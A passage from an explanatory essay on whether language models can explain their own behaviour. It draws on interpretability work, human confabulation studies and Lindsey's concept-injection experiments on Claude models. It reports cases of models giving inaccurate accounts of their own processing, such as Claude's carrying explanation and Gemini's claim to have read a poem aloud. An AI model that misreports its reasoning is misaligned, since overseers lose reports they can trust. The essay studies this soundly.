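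He also held that each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so a full physical account of one would require an account of the whole mind. If so, even a single answer could not be fully explained on its own, but it could still be partly explained. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and so established a cause of one answer without mapping the rest of the network.

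### How far understanding can compress

Emerson Pugh had a similar thought to Hayek's, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. His son George published the saying in 1977. It assumes that the capacity needed to understand a system grows at least as fast as the system does, which is often false. A tower with forty identical floors takes hardly any more effort to understand than one with four.

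The usual reply is that understanding is a form of compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises an account by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in which a person who understands something better can generate more information about it from less memorised information. For example, a formula and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. The number in Hayek's calculator example can be compressed too. The calculator can perform 500,000,000² additions of two different numbers. That figure is far too large for the display, but the display has room for 500,000,000, and the user only has to know to square it.

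Some subjects compress much better than others. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a lot that matters. Lillicrap and Kording expect general knowledge to be more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no formula generates such facts.

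They also reject the hope that a few quantities could summarise a brain, as temperature and pressure summarise a gas. This works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They advise studying how networks and brains learn. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers understand those lines, which give what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, but nobody had a comparable understanding of the millions of weights that training produced.

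Their case is strong against a short account of everything a network can do, but much weaker against a short account of one answer, which can leave out nearly all of the network's knowledge. For example, a medical model's knowledge of balloons has no bearing on its diagnosis of acid reflux. The single sentence "without the user's suggestion, I would have given a different diagnosis" lets a reader predict the result of a new run, if it is true.

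### A fully known microprocessor

Hayek's argument leaves open the possibility that an outside observer could succeed where a mind examining itself fails. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined how much outside observers can learn from complete data, using the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation of it to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, then applied standard neuroscience methods to the resulting data.

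Unlike brain researchers, they knew what a good answer would look like, because engineers can describe each step of the chip's operation down to the individual transistors. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example by adding the contents of two small stores called registers) and moves on to the next one.

In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors prevented all three games from starting. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of those 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but they belonged to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that the games used differently.

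Other methods gave results that were just as easy to misread. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring how parts influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that reduces all the activity to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of these results explained how the chip processes instructions.

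Jonas and Kording blame the methods, not the people using them. They suggest experiments that isolate a single operation, which they had not done, and better theories, since a researcher who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. People understand this chip because they designed it in modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain divides up in that way. Language models present a similar difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that a network's obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, often do not correspond to distinct functions.

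The study is also a direct warning about external tools for language models, because some of them closely resemble the methods it tested. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), training a probe on a network's activations is essentially the same as a standard technique for analysing brain scans. A probe could detect brightness in the chip's transistors without revealing anything about what they do.

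*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has about 175 billion weights, roughly 50 million times the number of transistors in the chip. The paper argues that if researchers can't interpret the smaller system even with complete knowledge of it, the same methods must be hopeless for the larger one. But the chip study tested a particular set of methods on three games. Researchers who study language models can choose any input and can replace one internal state with another instead of just destroying it. These advantages do not guarantee success, but they meet some of Jonas and Kording's requests.

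### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that researchers can know every number in a network without understanding it. But they are more optimistic, because they think a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. The network can handle inputs it has never seen only if it has learned regularities from its training data, and the computations that use those regularities are, in their view, the explanation.

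An explanation of a network can be held to two standards. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 met only the first standard.

Matching every layer is not enough, however, because an exact copy of the network would match perfectly and explain nothing. The explanation must also be shorter than the network and in terms a person can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want both, and point out that a zip file compresses data without making it easier to understand.

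They also adopt three conditions, from work by Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. In the diagnosis case, they would work like this:

- **Information.** A probe can tell from the activations whether the user suggested reflux.
- **Use.** Removing that information changes how the model makes its diagnosis.
- **Misrepresentation.** Adding it to a run without a suggestion makes the model behave as if the user had made one.

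The transistors that followed brightness met the first condition, which is why a correlation alone was misleading.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the view that networks contain such explanations with an argument borrowed from the philosophy of science. The original argument is that it would be a miracle if theories made so many correct new predictions without being at least roughly true. They argue that, similarly, a network's success on new inputs would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. This is a good reason to expect some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

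The argument also doesn't show that people could understand what they extracted. A network might depend on "alien concepts", which no one can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of what matters in such a system's behaviour. They offer this as a conjecture, without arguments, although they think their field cannot succeed unless it is true. *Understanding Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow range of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

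A network also contains its explanation only in the way that a clock contains an explanation of why its hands move. The mechanism is there, but someone has to work out what it does and describe it. To do this itself, the model needs a way to turn its activations into a description in words.

### How much a model would have to write

The crudest self-explanation would be a complete printout of the model's activations. Take a transformer with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each of which takes up 16 bits. Recording the stream once after every layer, at a single token position, requires

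80 × 8,192 × 16 = 10,485,760 bits

The model's output is far narrower. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token picks out one of 128,000 possibilities, which amounts to at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. A verbatim copy of the stream at that one position would therefore take

10,485,760 / 17 ≈ 617,000 tokens

Writing out the activations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 617 million tokens. That assumes each token carries the full 17 bits, which happens only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and such text would look like gibberish. Readable English is more predictable, so it carries less information per token and would take more tokens. The model would also create another 10.5 million bits of activations with each token it wrote, so it would always have more left to describe. This is the problem of room that remains from Hayek's argument.

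The comparison makes the task look harder than it is, because most of those bits are not new information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic functions, which means that the same weights and the same text produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Random sampling affects which token the model writes, but once the token is in the text, that uncertainty has gone. In the notation of information theory, where H stands for the uncertainty that remains,

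H(activations | weights, text) = 0

A person who has the weights therefore doesn't need a printout. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 17,000 bits, and together with the weights it is enough to recompute all 10.5 billion bits of the residual stream. But like the zip file, the prompt lets that person reproduce what happened in the network without explaining it.

The main difficulty is running the network, finding out which of its billions of bits affected the answer, and describing them in terms a reader understands. The description can be very short. For example, whether the user's suggestion changed the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, so the answer fits in a single token, but it is still hard to get right.

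### What a transformer can read of its own states

A model never receives its weights as input. They determine how each layer transforms the residual stream, but they do not appear at any token position where attention could read them. A user could not paste them into the prompt either, because at 16 bits per weight and 17 bits per token, the 175 billion weights of a model the size of GPT-3 would fill about 165 billion tokens. A model can still learn something about its tendencies through the effects of its weights. For example, Atkinson and colleagues trained a model that became able to describe its preferences.

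Activations are more accessible. Each layer reads the residual stream at its own position. Attention also reads from earlier positions, but only at the same depth in the network, so attention in layer 61 reads the earlier positions' streams as they stood after layer 60. It computes two things from each stream rather than copying it whole: a "key", which helps decide how much weight that position gets, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. Training determines what goes into both.

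Information inside the network can therefore move forward to later tokens and up to higher layers, but never back down. In the 80-layer model, this limits how a later position can use an earlier state:

| The earlier state forms in | Attention can read it at later positions in |
|---|---|
| Layer 10 | Layers 11 to 80 |
| Layer 60 | Layers 61 to 80 |
| Layer 79 | Layer 80 only |
| Layer 80 | No layer |

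When a state forms early, the model has many layers left to turn it into a report, as long as later layers don't overwrite it, but almost none remain when a state forms in layer 79.

The top layer's output can affect later positions only through the token the model writes. That output contains 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, and the token preserves at most 17 of them. Suppose the model gives "reflux" a probability of 51% and "ulcer" 49%, and then writes "reflux". At the next position, it receives the word but not the probabilities, so it has no direct record of how close the decision was. Attention can still read any signs of the competition that lower layers contained. While the model is processing a user's prompt, the top layer's output can't affect later positions even through the token, because the prompt already fixes the next word. The model therefore uses that output only at the prompt's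 last position.

One advantage of writing a token is that the information in it starts again at the bottom layer and can pass through all 80 layers. Models that reason in writing rely on this. But a report based on the model's own earlier words is not introspection in the sense used here. The architecture also allows a model to use activations that never appeared in the text, either within a single position or by attending to the lower layers of earlier positions. Whether a given model does this depends on the circuits it learned in training, and researchers have found some circuits that carry self-reports.

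## What experiments show about people explaining their own minds

Information in a human brain also has to reach the parts that produce speech before a person can report it. Psychologists have found that when it doesn't, people often confidently give a reason that had nothing to do with what they did. But in other experiments, people describe their own decisions better than a paid observer can.

### Misnaming the cause of a choice

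Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

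In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, learning a related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some of the expected answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

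Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for one person to hold both at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and the real one had not.

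Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own feelings and actions by judging which causes would be plausible, using beliefs they share with everybody else, rather than by consulting a memory of what happened in their minds. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may be applying a general belief about parties. On this account, people will be right whenever the true cause is noticeable and plausible, but an outsider will be right just as often.

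Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a job applicant's file, and five factors varied between readers: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read a file answered the same questions from brief descriptions of the factors.

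| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but this is no evidence of introspection, because the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

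### Explaining an action that came from elsewhere

Some striking confabulations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually produces speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. by showing a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

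When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had seen the shovel but not the snow. He didn't say "I don't know" or give any sign that he was guessing. In a similar test, the experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such accounts the "interpreter".

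These cases show that a person can fluently explain an action without access to its cause. They come from a handful of people with unusual brains, so they can't show how often other people do this.

Choice blindness experiments test for the effect in healthy people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

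People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces were very different, they noticed no more than 27%. The overall figure rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some people justified their choice by citing features found only in the swapped photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as "she smiled" about a solemn face. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices.

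The effect found with faces also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall (2010) describes a study in which people chose between two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

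Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out participants noticing the swap but being too polite to mention it. A memory failure is harder to rule out. Participants may forget which face they picked and, when the experimenter hands them a photograph and asks "why did you choose her?", accept that it was the one. This would leave open how well people know their reasons when nobody has misled them. The similarity between the two sets of explanations also does not show that ordinary ones are false, since a true account and an invented one can sound alike.

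### Objections to the sceptical reading

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate.

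The stocking study has a more serious flaw. Newell and Shanks object in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that position may not have been the immediate cause of the choice. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right with a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last, prefer the next". That rule would lead them to the right-most pair even if they gave no weight to its position. Shoppers who denied that position mattered would then have been roughly correct.

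They still did not report the rule, and a commentary on Newell and Shanks suggests why. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason based on quality was bound to be wrong. The commentary compares asking for a reason in this case to testing colour vision in dim light. Introspection might work well when people have a reason and fail when they don't. This objection is weaker against the detergent study, in which people had a real influence to report and could remember the words.

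*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or remembering afterwards. A shopper might accurately report comparing the fabrics without knowing why the last one seemed better. This argument defends the report as a description of the shopper's mental state, but the report would still be wrong about what caused the choice.

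The numbers from the job-applicant study also have problems. Each correlation covers only five factors. If we treat those as a random sample, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91, which is consistent with both no insight and a great deal of it. The study also measured true effects as differences between group averages. If a spilled cup of coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly and the average effect could still be zero. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to the influences on them.

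Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes use information without knowing that they do.

### Reports that hold up

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed a model of which reports to trust. People can say what they are attending to, because that information is in short-term memory. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and such answers account for many of the errors that sceptics cite.

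Ericsson and Simon's model has three levels of verbal report. At the first, a person says aloud words that are already in mind, such as the digits in a sum. At the second, the person puts a non-verbal thought into words, such as a mental image. At the third, the person has to select, infer or explain, for example by giving motives for an action. Only the third level should alter the thinking it describes, because it makes people attend to things they would otherwise ignore. Ericsson and Simon therefore prefer asking people to think aloud during a task to asking for reasons later. Practice at a task makes reporting harder, because the intermediate steps become automatic and people stop attending to them.

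They also explain how to judge a report without assuming that it is true. Someone could say they used subgoals to solve a problem without remembering any. But if they immediately name particular subgoals that fit both the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, the report is much harder to explain unless they remembered those subgoals.

This is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's position than the dispute suggests. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and can often describe intermediate results. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution came to him. The image may well have been real and may even have helped, but reporting it did not explain how he got from the monkeys to the pendulum. Ericsson and Simon would accept his report as data about the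 process, whereas Nisbett and Wilson stress how much it leaves out.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give to different considerations. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the simplest model of such a choice, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the home's score and adds up the results:

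value of a home = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weight₉ × score₉)

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A large home with a poor kitchen (scores of 0.9 and 0.2) is worth 0.715 to them, and a smaller one with an excellent kitchen (0.4 and 1.0) is worth 0.5, so they should choose the larger home. Given enough of their choices, a computer can infer the weights. The models also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute alone.

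Participants then reported their own weights. On average, the correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in a second that gave each person different pairs of homes. It was 0.57 in a third study, which used real films and had participants watch a trailer at the end. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate at reporting which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got it entirely right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

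Morris and colleagues then showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for accuracy. Observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. The participants were not paid for accuracy, so their advantage is unlikely to come from trying harder. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the participants' correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

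The advantage over observers shows that participants had information the observers lacked, but that information need not have come from introspection. Someone might remember hating a small flat and infer that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues think such inference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they acknowledge that they have not ruled it out.

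In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food choices. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave the top rank to the attribute that had most influenced their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing among nine attributes. But each participant made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed a large number of trials to measure accurately how much each attribute influenced one person's choices. Some of the apparent ignorance may therefore be measurement error.

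### What separates the successes from the failures

| Study | What people had to report | How the experimenters knew the answer | Did people beat observers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Effect of position | Compared choices across positions | Not tested |
| Detergent | Effect of memorised words | Compared students who had and had not learned them | No |
| Job applicant | Effect of five facts | Varied the facts between readers | No |
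| Swapped faces | Reasons for a choice | Knew which face the person had chosen | Not tested |
| Homes and films | Weights on nine attributes | Fitted a model to 100 choices | Yes |

The main difference is what people attended to. The people choosing homes had the nine attributes in front of them and instructions at the start to notice how they were choosing. Shoppers had no reason to attend to where a stocking lay on the table. Maier's participants saw the cord swing, but they could have done so without noticing how the hint affected their thinking.

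The true cause also has to be one that people would consider. Size is an obvious reason to prefer a home, but position seems an absurd reason to prefer a stocking. This also fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, and it could explain why people who chose homes were accurate at all. But it can't easily explain why they were more accurate than observers who had the same general beliefs and saw the same choices.

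The form of the question also mattered. People choosing homes rated every attribute on a scale, while the shoppers had to think of a cause themselves. But a direct question did not help the shoppers, so prompting alone is not enough. Real choices rarely come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues caution that people may have less insight when the influences on them are less explicit.

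### Confidence and the monitoring of one's own performance

Researchers who study metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, often use a simpler report, in which people say how sure they are that they are right. Such a report can be accurate even if the person hasn't inspected an inner state. Singh and colleagues cite 1997 work by Asher Koriat on people's predictions of what they will remember. These predictions can come from cues such as familiarity, with no access to the memory itself. For example, a student who has just reread a page may feel sure of remembering it because the words look familiar. The prediction will often be right, because familiarity often goes with good memory. To test whether a prediction comes from the cue or from the memory itself, an experimenter has to change the cue while leaving the memory alone, and see whether confidence changes too.

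Another difficulty is that confidence is easier to get right on easy tasks. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a measure called meta-d′ to account for this. It is the d′, or measure of discrimination, that an ideal observer would need for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's does.

Suppose three people judge whether a faint pattern is on the left or the right. Each says "right" on 84% of the trials where the pattern is on the right and on 16% of those where it is on the left, so each has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. They differ only in how often they say they are sure:

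| Person | Sure when correct | Sure when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 14% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 59% | 36% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 59% | 59% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Person A's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the evidence behind the answers allows. Person B's confidence does so only as well as an ideal observer's would with half B's d′, and person C's confidence is unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

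Even a perfect ratio does not prove self-monitoring. The ideal observer in this calculation has one signal, which is positive when the pattern seems on the right and negative when it seems on the left. The observer chooses an answer from the signal's sign and sets its confidence by the signal's size. Nothing in the calculation represents the observer's own performance. Singh and colleagues therefore stress that confidence can track accuracy through first-order evidence alone, meaning evidence about the task.

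In 2017, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw compared this kind of model, called first-order, with a second-order one. In a first-order model, people always choose the side the signal favours, so their confidence in a two-way choice can't fall below 50%. Yet people sometimes press a button and know at once that it was the wrong one. A first-order model can explain this only if more evidence arrives after the answer. In a second-order model, people base their confidence on both the answer they gave and a separate but related signal.

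To see how this works, let each signal average +1 when the pattern is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, with the same amount of noise as before. The signal behind the answer is slightly positive, so the person says "right", but the second signal is −1. By itself, the second signal implies a probability of only 12% that the pattern was on the right. The person's own answer is evidence too, because such answers are correct 84% of the time. If the noise in the two signals is independent, combining them gives

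odds of "right" = (0.12 / 0.88) × (0.84 / 0.16) ≈ 0.72

which is a probability of about 42%. The person has answered "right" and thinks it was probably a mistake.

Researchers can fit both models to people's answers and confidence ratings and see which predicts them better. Fleming and Daw note that the second-order calculation is the same one a person would use to judge someone else's performance. Self-monitoring can therefore be a kind of inference that uses evidence from inside the system instead of its visible behaviour.

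Animal studies have the same ambiguity. When animals behaved as if they knew they were uncertain, critics offered explanations that required only first-order evidence. According to Singh and colleagues, progress eventually required recording brain activity as well as behaviour.

### Three theories of self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they report on their own minds. One theory, defended by David Armstrong and William Lycan, is that people have an inner sense that scans mental states much as vision scans the world. A related proposal is that a dedicated mechanism monitors mental states. If so, damage to that mechanism could remove a person's self-knowledge without affecting their decisions. The mechanism would also explain why people who chose homes did better than observers. P.S. is harder to explain this way, because a monitor that received nothing from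 the other hemisphere should have left him with nothing to say.

Peter Carruthers argues that people understand themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others. They have more evidence in their own case, including feelings, mental images and inner speech, but they still have to interpret it. This fits the confabulations well, since P.S. saw his hand choose a shovel and made sense of it as a stranger might have. The theory is also consistent with the advantage over observers in the results for homes, because someone who thinks "too small" while looking at a home has evidence that an observer can't see.

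According to the transparency view, which Alex Byrne defends, people usually answer questions about their minds by looking at the world. To find out whether I believe it will rain, I consider whether it will rain, without scanning my mind or watching my own behaviour. This works because the evidence that settles the question also forms my belief.

The method is much less reliable for identifying causes. A shopper asked "why did you choose these?" will consider the stockings and think of their knit and sheerness, which are the qualities people mentioned. Someone holding a swapped photograph will find reasons in that photograph. Reviewing the symptoms likewise cannot reveal that the user's suggestion influenced the acid-reflux diagnosis.

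The interpretation and transparency theories explain the errors more naturally than the inner-sense theory does. Each may be right about a different question, since people could use transparency to report a belief and interpretation to explain an action.

### What carries over to language models

A self-report is hard to judge without independent evidence of what caused the behaviour. The sceptical experimenters had this evidence because they varied the cause themselves, and Morris and colleagues got it by fitting a model to people's choices. Asking people whether their explanation feels right can't replace it, because people defended swapped photographs as confidently as the ones they had chosen.

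A person's self-report should also be compared with an observer's account. Nisbett and Wilson proposed to count as awareness only a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". They suggested a useful variation in which stockbrokers are asked how they weigh different facts about a company, and then how a colleague weighs them. If the answer about the colleague predicts the broker's own choices just as well, the broker may only be repeating what the profession teaches. Nisbett and Bellows gave their observers only a summary of each factor, while Morris and colleagues' observers were harder to outperform because they saw every choice.

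The way models learn to describe themselves limits how far they can be compared with people. People also take explanations from their culture, but a model's training text is full of first-person accounts by beings with bodies, memories and working habits that the model doesn't have. This may explain Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud. A model that confabulates like a person may therefore be imitating the result of human self-interpretation without having anything like Gazzaniga's interpreter. A model may also describe its uncertainty correctly and modestly because people write that way.

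Thinking aloud also differs between people and language models. In Ericsson and Simon's account, speaking can leave a person's thinking essentially unchanged. But a language model's written reasoning is always part of the process it reports.

In other respects, models are much easier to study than people. A researcher can run a model again on the same text with one change, but can't return a shopper to the moment before a choice and move one stocking. Researchers can also set a model's internal states directly, whereas psychologists have to infer most of a person's inner states from behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares Lindsey's concept injection to "targeted digital neurosurgery".

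## Placing a known state in a model and asking about it

In concept injection, researchers choose the pattern they add to a model's activations, so they can check the model's report against a known answer. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, first published such experiments in October 2025. Most later work either repeats them on other models or looks for a more mundane explanation of the results.

### How to inject a concept

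The researcher first needs a vector that stands for a concept. To get one for bread, Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the model began its reply. He did the same for 100 other words, such as "gondolas" and "vinegar", and subtracted their average:

concept vector = stream for "bread" − average stream for the other words

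The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, such as the fact that the model is about to answer somebody, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. He made 50 such vectors, for words ranging from "dust" to "secrecy".

The researcher then runs the model on a different text and adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, multiplied by a number that sets the strength:

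new stream = old stream + strength × concept vector

Suppose the stream had only three numbers. If "bread" gives (4, 1, 3) and the average of the other words is (2, 1, 4), the concept vector is the difference, (2, 0, −1). Adding it at strength 2 means adding twice that vector, so a stream of (5, 3, 0) becomes (9, 3, −2). Every later layer then computes from the altered numbers.

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its answer. Sham trials use identical text.

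A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the concept or something close to it. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept. This last rule enforces Lindsey's criterion of internality, since the bread vector makes the model more likely to write "bread", and the model could then notice the odd word in its own text. One trial with "amphitheaters" was a failure by Lindsey's rules because Claude first denied any injected thought, wrote the word while describing its normal state, and only then remarked that this was odd.

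In an ordinary conversation, a model's correct report might always come from the text. Injection removes this doubt because the text in injected and sham trials is identical up to the first word of the answer, so somebody who reads only that text can't tell them apart. If the model's answers differ between the two, the difference must come from its activations. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical about much of this research, agree that the design meets the requirement for privileged access.

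The experimenter still knows the right answer only approximately. A vector that Lindsey calls "bread" may also represent other things in the model, and he acknowledges that it is difficult to establish exactly what a vector means. Models never encounter injections in training or ordinary use, so they may be better or worse at reporting states that arise naturally.

### What Claude detected

Lindsey tested nine Claude models released up to the summer of 2025. The two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best, and each detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

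A success rate of 20% is interesting because there were no false alarms in 100 sham trials, though that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The 20% is also imprecise, because Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many combinations also tends to inflate the rate. But the gap between injected and sham trials is much too large to be due to chance.

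The best layer was about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, and success fell sharply on either side. Since Lindsey used the same layer to compute a vector and to inject it, this peak may reflect where the model represents concepts as well as where it can detect them. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At lower strengths, the model usually detected nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's output. With "dust" injected, for example, the model wrote that it saw a speck of dust, and with "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text.

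Sometimes the concept influenced the answer without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with famous people, countries, objects and verbs.

Training beyond the initial text-prediction phase made a large difference. Models that had completed only that phase often raised false alarms and never did better on injected trials than on sham ones. Lindsey also tried versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these raised many false alarms, while others detected more injections than the public versions of the same models. A model's reports can therefore understate or overstate what it detects, depending on how willing it is to say that it has thoughts.

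Describing the experiment in the prompt also helped. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In ordinary use nobody tells a model to expect tampering, so this lower figure may better indicate what it would report unprompted.

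Even a successful answer may be partly invented. Claude often adds that the thought feels "overly intense" or seems to come from outside. The experiment can confirm that there was a thought about bread, but not what the thought felt like.

### Thoughts, text and words put in the model's mouth

An injection might make the model hallucinate that the word "bread" appeared in its prompt. To test this, Lindsey showed the model an unrelated sentence and injected a concept at the sentence's token positions. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All nine models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was the same as before, which makes the earlier peak less likely to be a fluke.

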